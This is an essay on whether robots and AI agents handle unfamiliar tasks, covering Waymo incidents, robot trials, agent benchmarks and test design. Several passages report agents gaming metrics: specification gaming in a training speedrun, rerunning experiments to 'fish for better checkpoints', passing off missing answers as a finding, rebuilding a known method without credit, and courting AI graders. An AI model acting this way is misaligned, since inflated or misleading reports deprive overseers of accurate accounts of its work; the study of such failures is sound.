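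The violations continued in 2026. By mid-January the district had counted 24, as Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Schools in Atlanta had recorded another nine since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026).

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes one case in detail. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

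In this case the software correctly detected that it was uncertain, but the human agent's answer made things worse. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but this one didn't. Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American driving licence, since Waymo accepts local licences from its staff in the Philippines. The agent was in Michigan, so the lack of an American licence seems unlikely to explain the bad advice.

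The school bus violations are stronger evidence against Waymo than the power cut, because stopped school buses are common and familiar. Every American driver has to know the rule, and the company needed several attempts to teach it to its cars. We can't tell whether 24 violations is a high rate or a low one without knowing how many stopped buses the cars waited for or passed legally. The five human drivers suggest that people aren't very good at following the rule either.

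Raw crash counts also need careful reading, because the federal reporting rule counts any physical contact. Infobae reports that Waymo's cars had 797 crashes in six months under this rule. In about 41% of the vehicle crashes Waymo has reported under it, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

### Whether Waymo mastered the open world or narrowed it

Optimists can argue that a city street, with its pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, is an open world. They can also argue that driverless cars' performance carries over to new places. Waymo (2026) reports that its safety results held up as the service expanded to airports and to Atlanta, which has its own road layout and traffic patterns. Carol Flannagan, a road safety researcher at the University of Michigan, says in the same announcement that this consistency across places strengthens the conclusions.

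Sceptics can reply that Waymo removed much of the difficulty beforehand. People first drive its cars around each new city to map it, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). None of the five areas in the crash comparison gets much snow. Waymo's cars are at "Level 4" on the industry's scale, which means they do all the driving, but only under certain conditions. Level 5, which has no such conditions, doesn't exist yet. Waymo also combines learned software with conventional engineering, so its record doesn't show what a robot trained only by imitation could do.

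Both accounts are accurate, but they describe different parts of the problem. Waymo can choose which cities and weather its cars drive in, but it can't control what other people do on the road, and its cars have coped with that for 271 million miles. They seem to handle an open world within limits the company sets. Waymo plans to open in Toronto in 2028, and a winter there would test the limit on weather.

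The crash figures also leave out cars that stop and wait for help, so an evening in San Francisco could look good in the statistics even if stopped cars held up traffic. Koopman similarly complains in Infobae that dashboards of overall safety can play down embarrassing traffic jams and unusual cases.

Waymo as a whole comes close to meeting Bendale and Boult's definition of open-world recognition. The car detects that something is uncertain, a person identifies it, and engineers later change the software for the whole fleet. But the learning happens in an office over weeks, and it can take several tries, as it did with the school buses.

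### Robots that handle things

Most working robots don't operate in the open world. Five million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, according to International Federation of Robotics figures cited by Market Business News, and the great majority repeat fixed movements or have a person controlling them. The exceptions show that robots still need closely controlled surroundings when they have to grip things.

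Amazon's Vulcan, one of the most capable robots already in use, is a fixed arm that puts items into storage shelves and takes them out, adjusting its grip for anything from a book to a bag of sweets. Rivière and Denain report that it works at close to human speed and calls a person in the rare cases it can't handle. Roboticists they interviewed put the reliability of such warehouse robots above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%. If an arm handled 300 items an hour, it would need help three times an hour at 99% reliability and about once every three hours at 99.9%.

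Vulcan copes with objects that vary widely, which is one of the things sceptics doubt robots can do. But it works in an area that people don't enter, and it can barely move from its spot. If it can't pick up an item, the item stays on the shelf and nothing breaks.

Figure's humanoids had a narrower job at BMW. During a ten-month pilot in 2025 at a factory in South Carolina, they positioned sheet-metal parts for welding. They moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds, and helped to build more than 30,000 cars. Market Business News reports that BMW put up extra barriers and partitions for the pilot and improved the factory's 5G network. BMW made these changes even though the robots were human-shaped, supposedly so that they could work in places designed for people. The totals are good evidence of endurance at one task, but they don't show how often a person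 had to step in.

Galbot's pharmacy robot, which needed new training for every new item, had the even simpler task of dropping boxes from shelves into a chute for delivery workers. Understanding AI saw it take around 40 seconds per item in May 2026, although Galbot said that newer installations were twice as fast. The shelves and the chute stayed the same, so a new product was one of the few unfamiliar things the robot could encounter, and a person who had stocked shelves for a day could handle one without training.

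Vulcan shows that robots can handle new objects, so Galbot's difficulty reflects the limits of one system more than those of robots in general. Still, a pharmacy can manage retraining because it knows when a new product is coming, whereas a household robot would encounter new objects without warning.

At a robotics conference in Boston in May 2026, Xinrui Bi of the Chinese maker AgiBot said that robots can't yet run fully by themselves at scale because there isn't enough data, according to NDTV. John Black of Brain Corp, whose robots clean floors and check shop shelves, said that vision-language-action models (VLAs) are "nowhere close" to the required safety levels, because even their builders can't fully see why they act as they do. Black's argument benefits his company, which sells narrow robots, but Bi's remark goes against the interests of AgiBot, which sells humanoids.

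### Home robots that come with a helper

Two companies now sell general-purpose home robots that come with human help. 1X charges $20,000 for early access to its humanoid Neo, or $499 a month, and has said American deliveries will start in 2026. Market Business News reports that 1X promises "basic autonomy" and that owners can schedule a remote expert for tasks that are complicated or new to the robot.

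Weave promises that its wheeled robot, Isaac 1, will do the laundry and a daily tidy-up autonomously by default, and that a remote operator will take over when needed so that the company can guarantee a finished job. The blogger Manton Reece, who quotes this promise, objects that a robot isn't ready for sale until it can work fully autonomously and keep what it records private to the home. He argues that a robot, unlike software, can't go on sale unfinished and improve later.

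Reece is right that privacy is a real problem, since a stranger may be looking through the robot's cameras at someone's bedroom. His other point is less convincing, because Isaac 0, Weave's earlier robot, needed less help after Weave trained its model on the company's own data.

Buyers' experiences are much less well documented than the makers' promises. Market Business News describes 1X's announcements as company plans, not evidence of widespread use in homes. An owner's record of how often an operator connected, for how long and for which chores would be more informative than the marketing. Without such records, nobody outside the companies can tell whether a finished load of laundry reflects the robot's skill or the operator's.

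Neo's price limits how much remote help 1X can provide. If a remote operator costs $20 an hour, the whole monthly fee would pay for 25 hours, or less than 50 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot itself. A subscription business can therefore survive only if the robot does most of its work alone or customers rarely use it. This gives 1X a strong reason to reduce the help, though it could also do so by declining difficult jobs.

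A remote Waymo agent answers a question and moves on to another car, but a person operating a home robot's arms remotely can do nothing else until the chore is finished. Waymo's software also determines when to request help, whereas Neo's owners must recognise which tasks the robot can't do and schedule an expert in advance.

### Knowing when to stop

A machine can be useful in an open world without being able to handle all of it, provided that it stops when it is out of its depth and someone can step in. Suppose that a robot does N tasks, handles a share a of them correctly, and recognises a share d of the rest as beyond it. Then

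calls for help = N(1 − a)d

unnoticed failures = N(1 − a)(1 − d)

Over 1,000 tasks, a robot that handles 99% of them but recognises only half of its problems would call for help 5 times and fail unnoticed 5 times. A robot that handles 95% and recognises 98% of its problems would call for help 49 times and fail unnoticed only once. The less skilful robot is safer, but needs nearly ten times as much help. Published success rates usually give only the share of tasks handled, so a customer can't tell from them which kind of robot they are buying.

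The formula assumes that stopping is harmless and that help is prompt and correct. Stopping is harmless for Vulcan, but not for a car in the middle of an intersection, as happened in San Francisco during the power cut. Help was also slow during the power cut, and the agent in Michigan gave incorrect help.

Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so NASA's Ingenuity helicopter had to fly by itself, and it completed 72 flights. But it flew through nearly empty air over ground with no people, and few places on Earth that need robots are as simple.

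Premise 2 can therefore be true of a product that works well. A robot that is reliable only near its training data, but can detect when it has moved away from it, can pause or hand over to a remote operator instead of breaking a plate. A basic VLA can't detect this, so until engineers add a dependable way to do so, someone has to watch the robot or choose its chores carefully.

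## How AI agents without bodies handle unfamiliar tasks

A robot may fail in an unfamiliar kitchen because its gripper is clumsy or it was trained on too few recorded movements, even if it has identified everything on the counter. Software agents avoid both problems. An agent is a language model that works on a computer by itself for minutes or days, running programs, reading files and choosing each step after it gets the result of the last. Its training data includes much of the text on the internet. If premise 2 is true of AI in general, not only of robots, agents should also become unreliable on tasks unlike anything in that text.

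### Proofs that no training set contained

In its strongest form, premise 2 would mean that AI can only reproduce or slightly vary what people have already done. Mathematics now refutes that. Zvi, in *AI #196*, a weekly newsletter on AI, reports that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s above 1 is the endless sum

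ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Riemann thought that every s at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from a well-understood series at the negative even numbers. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard formula for that count is off by at most about 1.1 million. The actual error is about 38,000. Computers had checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception, but there are infinitely many zeros, so no amount of checking could have proved the hypothesis.

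Nobody had a proof before, so no training set contained one. The original proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines. Because Alpöge took part, the result doesn't show what Claude could have done alone.

A sceptic can reply, as with the sweet potato in the air fryer, that the model only put old steps in a new order. This is true of every proof in Lean, because the checker accepts only permitted steps, and it is largely true of human proofs. But there are so many possible sequences that nobody could find the right one by looking for something similar. If finding it still counts as staying near the training data, premise 2 no longer rules anything out.

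### Why mathematics is a special case

A new problem in mathematics has the same rules as an old one. In the language of distribution shift, the inputs change but the test of a valid step doesn't. A failed attempt also costs only computing time, and a computer can recognise a successful one. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 at a proof succeeds. If a company runs 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

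1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

Lean then picks out the ten or so correct proofs. If the task were to write a good business plan, somebody would have to find the ten good plans among 9,990 bad ones. An automatic checker also helps in training, because it can grade any number of practice attempts without a person.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement in Lean expresses the original problem. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) describes this step for an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. Physicists appointed by OpenAI have affirmed the Lean version, but the company has not yet released the 1,147-page written version.

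Software is partly like this too, because a program either runs or doesn't. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop. Operating systems are a familiar kind of program, but the experiment shows how far an agent can get when it can test each part of its work.

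Many measurable goals are easier to cheat on than proofs checked by Lean. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models had to shorten the time it takes to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy on a single chip. Claude Fable 5 excelled at this and at specification gaming, which means meeting the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose.

### Puzzles designed to be unfamiliar

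ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of small interactive games without instructions. A player must experiment to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The scoring compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed, so trying everything at random gets a low score.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9% for the model. In it, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says that the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels and had become better at exploring unfamiliar environments.

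Part of the improvement came from changes to the test conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, originally scored 13.3% on the public games. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) explains that the official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions as well. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed the older history instead of deleting it, the score rose to 38.3%. A person who lost the same information would also do badly, so the 13.3% score only partly measured how AI copes with novelty.

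MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building agents, says Astra achieved its score with a set-up that kept its reasoning, an advantage the older models in OpenAI's chart did not have. It would be fairer to compare Astra's score with 38.3%, if the games were comparable, and the gain would still be very large.

This is the best evidence so far against premise 2 for software agents, because learning the rules during the game is close to what Bendale and Boult required of an open-world system. However, each game is a small closed world with a definite end, and developers can practise on the public ones. Boult and colleagues warned that any procedure for generating novelties has this problem. MindStudio reports that the ARC Prize team also cautioned against treating the score as proof of general intelligence.

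The same model does worse on more ordinary tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a computer. Office programs and web forms are much more common in training data than newly invented games, so unfamiliarity is probably not the main reason for the lower score.

### Work without an answer key

Epoch AI, the research group that published the survey of robot tasks, has tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked the results against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A model's score is the share of requirements it met, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

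*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. They did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart with too much information.

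*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six recent models met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

The finding that no model passed any task is weaker evidence against the models than it sounds, because tasks tend to be dropped from the test once a model can do them. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task, for example, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and the group now partly automates that step. The 82% figure also doesn't measure the labour a model saves, since a person still has to find the faults before correcting them.

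The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of jobs, with 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare each result with work that a professional was paid for, and count it as a success only if it is at least as good. When the index began, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. About eight months later, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, and newer models have appeared since.

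The evaluators also tried using AI judges, which ranked the models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 a success rate almost three times as high as human judges did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model was flawed. To notice the flaw, a judge would have to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, and operating such programs is among current agents' weakest skills.

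### Inventing something that a model has not seen

None of these jobs requires a new idea. To test whether agents can produce one, Epoch asked them to devise a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time for experiments and no internet access.

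On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded gains from breaking the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%, and most of that seems to have come from older methods that Sol had already learned. Epoch's figure for Fable 5 is 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

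Both agents exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary randomly from run to run, so the best of several can make a useless technique look helpful. If the scores of a useless technique have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. The agents' logs show that both had recognised this would inflate the score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the network).

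Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably learned about SDPO in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither model matched the original. Fable 5 did not match it either when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text.

This doesn't fit premise 2 very well. If distance from the training data had been the main obstacle, supplying the answer should have removed it. Much of the difficulty seems to be in running a long series of experiments competently, whether or not the idea is new. Figure's robots showed a similar pattern, since Helix 2.5 did about as well in unfamiliar homes as an older model did where it had trained.

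AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test with a looser goal. Its organisers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and asked the papers' authors to review what the agents wrote. The agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they had six days, web access and $3,000 to run the model, Claude Opus 4.8.

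The human reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. The agents had read the literature, set up their machines and run hundreds of experiments without help. But they abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day, often on the basis of poor or artificial data, and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. Automated reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their budgets, and one declared its project complete seven hours early.

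Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. Opus 4.8 is also no longer a leading model. However, a larger experiment of a different kind supports the same conclusion. The AI company Prime Intellect had several models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, do research without internet access. Some models chose and ran their experiments much better than others, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

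### Running a business

A shop is a more open setting than a research project, because customers can ask for anything and may try to take advantage of the seller. In Anthropic's Project Vend, which began in 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts and it sold metal cubes for less than they cost. Later that year, newer models with better tools largely stopped the losses, but people could still persuade the agent to consider bad deals.

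The models have improved a lot since then. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales staff about park and water projects before bidding opened. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, then prepared prices and a marketing plan.

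That is an impressive response to a request of a few lines, and few people could have done the reading as quickly. But the newsletter had no sales record when Mollick described it. Project Vend's problems came from dealing with customers over weeks, so even a good business plan doesn't test whether AI agents still have those problems.

Mollick's other example is better evidence about novelty. He asked Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard with a few lit keys into a game console, and he knew of no public instructions for doing this. The model studied the code of the keyboard's two control apps and learned how to change the lights and detect turns of the knob. It then wrote six games, which worked on the first try. The device was unfamiliar, but the model could investigate it and the goal was clear.

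### Asking, guessing and declining

An agent that doesn't know an answer, or doesn't know what a user wants, can ask, guess or decline. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. In October and November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. It was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

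The rate corresponds to 1 − d in the earlier formula for unnoticed failures, where d is the share of a machine's problems that it recognises. The rate doesn't measure how many questions the model gets wrong overall. A model that knows 90 answers out of 100 and guesses on half of the rest makes five errors, as many as one that knows 50 and guesses on a tenth of the rest.

Such large differences between leading models suggest that developers can influence how often a model guesses. One way is through scoring. Suppose that a training test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −c for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average, so it pays to answer only when

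p > c / (1 + c)

If there is no penalty for a wrong answer (c = 0), even a wild guess is worthwhile. With a penalty of c = 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. The scheme works only if the model can estimate this probability, p, which is harder on unfamiliar tasks.

Declining to state a fact is different from realising that a request is unclear. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. He says it often does more than it was asked and is good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. This is one reviewer's judgment, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company had more work to do on making its new models nice to work with.

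Asking a question often takes less time than a mistake would waste. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and doing the wrong job wastes an hour. Guessing the more likely meaning wastes 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes on average, so it is better to ask a question that takes a minute to answer. But an agent that asked about every detail would be useless to someone like Mollick, who wanted a business that needed almost none of his time. Fable 5.2 filled the gaps in his request with its own choices, and he was pleased with the result. A good agent therefore has to estimate how unclear a request is and how much harm a wrong guess would do, neither of which the hallucination rate measures.

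### Whether open-ended work will catch up

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They call advanced AI a transformative technology and take the prospect of automated AI research seriously, so they aren't sceptics of Brooks's kind. But they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than the pace of technical progress does. Their evidence is not fully independent of the evidence from the rejected papers, since both appeared in the same newsletter. The results from Epoch and the Remote Labor Index come from other groups and also show a large difference between the two kinds of task.

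The difference may last because architectural designs are harder to grade than proofs or programs. A computer can grade each proof or program, so developers can train a model on millions of them. Grading a design takes either a person, who is slow and expensive, or another model. If developers trained against the AI judges that put GPT-5.5's success rate at nearly three times its true value, the model could improve its score by producing more convincing pictures of faulty buildings. Hong found that models also rated their own output above better human work, so having models grade their own work wouldn't solve the problem.

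The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap to close. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

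For that to be good evidence, either skill at checkable problems must carry over to open-ended ones, or AI research must itself be checkable enough to improve in the same way. AI research does seem partly checkable, since experiments on training methods produce scores, but Sol and Fable 5 used such scores to make weak techniques look better. The trend gives some support to the idea that skill carries over. Human judges, not automatic checkers, recorded the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% on freelance projects. The score of Anthropic's best public model on Epoch's work tasks also rose from 65% to 82% between the October and November rounds, if the two rounds are comparable.

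We can't tell from these figures whether the chasm is growing. Once a model scores 99.9% on a checkable test, its score can hardly rise further, so progress on open-ended work will make the gap look smaller. But ability on checkable work could still be improving faster, because mathematicians can always supply harder problems. Kapoor and colleagues' main forecast doesn't depend on the answer, since companies and governments could be slow to change even if models became equally good at both kinds of work.

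Housework includes both tasks that a machine can check and tasks that need a person's judgment. A camera can usually confirm that a cup is in the sink, but only the owner can decide whether a room is tidy enough. Hindustan Times reports that general models are also getting better at controlling simulated robots, and that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test using two-armed robots, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. But a company can run 10,000 attempts at a proof at once and discard the failures, whereas a robot in a home has to make its attempts one at a time and can break dishes when it fails.

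## What evidence would settle the question

Many published results can't settle the dispute because there were too few trials, the developer chose the tasks, or nobody tested the same robot on familiar tasks for comparison. Some researchers have begun to build tests that could fix these problems.

### From single steps to whole chores

The calculation for Figure's 61-step dishwasher video applies to any chore. If a robot does each of n steps correctly with probability p, the steps are independent and it can't repair its mistakes, it completes the chore with probability

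p^n

A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete the 61-step dishwasher sequence in 54% of its runs (0.99^61). To complete it 90% of the time, the robot could make only one mistake in about 580 steps.

The ability to repair mistakes changes these numbers a lot. If the robot notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes, the probability becomes

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n

| Steps right first time | Mistakes repaired | 61-step chores completed |
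|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 4% |
| 95% | 80% | 54% |
| 99% | None | 54% |
| 99% | 50% | 74% |
| 99% | 80% | 89% |

A robot that makes five times as many mistakes is therefore just as reliable if it repairs four out of five of them.

Mistakes may also cluster. Suppose a robot never makes a mistake in half of all homes and gets 98% of steps right in the others. Its average is still 99%, but it would complete 65% of chores, instead of the 54% it would complete if it got 99% of steps right in every home. Since nobody knows in advance how mistakes will cluster, testers should measure whole chores instead of multiplying the success rates of single steps.

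### How much a trial can prove

In 30 rented homes, Figure's Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56.4%. Another 420 trials would probably give a slightly different figure. The usual 95% confidence interval for a success rate s measured in n trials is

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n)

which gives 56.4% ± 4.7%, or about 52% to 61%. If many teams ran such trials and calculated intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

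The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but Figure ran an average of 14 in each home. A sagging mattress or a dark living room could spoil several of them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise warns that trials may be correlated if they share a setup or an operator. With m trials per home and a correlation of ρ between trials in the same home, the variance grows by a factor of

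1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.1, the factor is 2.3, so the 420 trials contain as much information as 183 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 49% to 64%. If every trial in a home always had the same result, ρ would be 1, the 420 trials would contain as much information as 30 independent ones, and the interval would run from 39% to 74%. The true ρ must be below 1 because the robot succeeded at least once in every home, but calculating it would require separate results for each home.

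Adding homes therefore improves the estimate more than adding trials in each home. With ρ at 0.1, doubling the trials in the same 30 homes would give as much information as 227 independent trials, while spreading the same number of trials over 60 homes would give as much as 365. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for controlling robot hands, applies the same reasoning to objects. Abuelsamen calculates that estimating the success rate with unfamiliar objects to within ten percentage points takes about 93 different objects. Of the 40 papers that state how many unfamiliar objects they used, half used ten or fewer.

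The formula above doesn't work when a robot never fails, because it gives an interval of zero width. A simple substitute is the rule of three. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)^n. This falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so after n clean runs a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing 99% reliability takes about 300 clean runs, and showing 99.9% takes about 3,000. If the robot fails once, showing 99% takes about 475 runs. At ten minutes per chore, 3,000 runs would take 500 hours, and if they all took place in one kitchen, they would show little about how the robot performs in other kitchens.

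Most robot research falls far short of this. In Abuelsamen's survey, the papers that report how many real trials they ran for each task or condition most often report ten. A robot that succeeds in all ten could still have a failure rate of about 26%. A difference between 60% and 70% success over 20 trials can easily arise by chance, so many claimed improvements may be luck.

Testers can run fewer trials when they only want to know which of two policies is better. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a method that gives credit for partial progress and stops the trials once the answer is clear. Abuelsamen cites a difference between policies that took 80 trials to establish when each was scored as a success or failure, but 18 with graded scores.

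### A fair test

The developer would freeze the model before outsiders chose the homes, objects and tasks, so the developer could not have collected data for them. Even careful researchers tend to choose novelty that suits their experiment. In Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the team picked kinds of novelty that were easy to set up and avoided those that would have made a large share of runs fail. That is sensible for comparing two policies, because a test that both fail can't show which is better, but the results give little evidence of how much harm novelty does in general.

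Both sides would agree on the scoring rules before the first run. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends stating the exact conditions, using several measures besides the success rate and describing how each policy fails. The graders shouldn't know which policy they are judging, and someone should check their work. When Toyota had other people recheck about a quarter of its runs, they disagreed with the original judgment of success in 2.3% of those runs. An error of that size hardly matters for a robot that succeeds half the time, but it is too large for a test meant to prove 99% reliability, where only 1% of runs may fail.

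Every human intervention would count as a failure to do the job alone. The graders would also note whether the robot asked for help or a person had to step in without being asked. Some requests should be impossible, such as fetching a cup that isn't there, to test whether the robot stops.

The organisers would publish every run. Some existing tests come close. *RoboChallenge* (2025) runs submitted models on its own robots and by default shows all results to all participants. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which three people score each real run without knowing which policy produced it, and the organisers release the videos and scores. They bar commercial companies from taking part in the official evaluation, and they check each model on hidden layouts to catch developers who have tuned it to the public ones. However, they supply 100 demonstrations of every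 real task beforehand, so the real-robot part of the test measures how well robots learn known tasks. A verified place on the leaderboard also requires publishing the model and code, which many companies would refuse to do.

A human beginner should attempt the same tasks. RoboDojo's overview lists a human expert, but a beginner is a better comparison for unfamiliar work. If someone who has never been in the house can't start the washing machine either, the robot's failure proves little. A second person should do the tasks by operating the robot remotely, to distinguish failures of the robot's software from failures of its hands.

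Finally, the organisers would report each kind of novelty separately, next to a familiar task of similar difficulty. In Physical Intelligence's tests of π0.5, leaving web data out of the training hardly changed success with familiar objects (83% to 82%) but cut success with unfamiliar objects from 94% to 74%. A single average would have obscured most of that effect. The full model did better with unfamiliar objects than with familiar ones, perhaps because the unfamiliar ones were easier to pick up, so the comparison would be more useful if the objects were equally hard to handle.

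Nobody can test every combination of changes, since six features with four settings each already give 4,096. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) proposes using a statistical model to pick whichever combination would be most informative to test next. This worked better than choosing at random when checked against over 700 real runs for each of three tasks.

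### The closest attempt so far

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to this design. In September and October 2026, paid evaluators at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories, invented tasks using whatever objects were there. For each of 5,699 tasks, they ran two models in the same conditions without knowing which was which. The study covered eight models and four robots, whereas *RoboArena* used one type of robot.

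No model succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six task categories, such as stacking things or handling cloth. Success rates fell from 30.7% on the tasks evaluators considered easiest to 0.4% on the hardest.

In a separate track, the researchers fine-tuned five of the models on 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded at the test site with the same robot. The best model on each of three robots then succeeded 82% to 94% of the time. On the fourth, a Unitree humanoid, no model completed any of its five tasks.

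This seems to support premise 2 strongly, but the two tracks used different tasks, so part of the difference may come from difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. The study also did not include π0.7 or Helix 2.5, and its results may not apply to them. Finding out would require their makers to let outsiders choose the tasks.

The study also compared three general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with five robot-trained vision-language-action models. In 901 direct comparisons, the general-purpose model got further 394 times, the robot model got further 265 times, and they tied 242 times. Robot training gave no overall advantage on unfamiliar tasks, which is a problem for companies that rely on it. The result also suggests that progress in general AI could help robots even if robot data stays scarce.

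### Results that would count against each side

The dispute contains three claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Would count against sceptics | Would count against optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Today's systems fail outside their training data | A frozen model does nearly as well on outsiders' new tasks as on equally hard familiar ones | It does the familiar tasks reliably but fails at most of the new ones |
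| Demonstrations overstate ability | Robots repeat the filmed tasks in strangers' homes about as often as viewers expect | They do so much less often |
| Current methods cannot get there | Failures fall steeply as data grows, and new tasks need fewer and fewer demonstrations | Failures level off over several doublings of data, and new tasks stay just as expensive |

The claim that robots fail outside their training data can be tested by comparing their success rates on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. A robot that succeeds 56% of the time on both is unskilled, but unfamiliarity isn't the cause. The two sides could agree in advance that a difference of less than 10 percentage points refutes the sceptics, more than 30 refutes the optimists, and anything in between leaves the question open.

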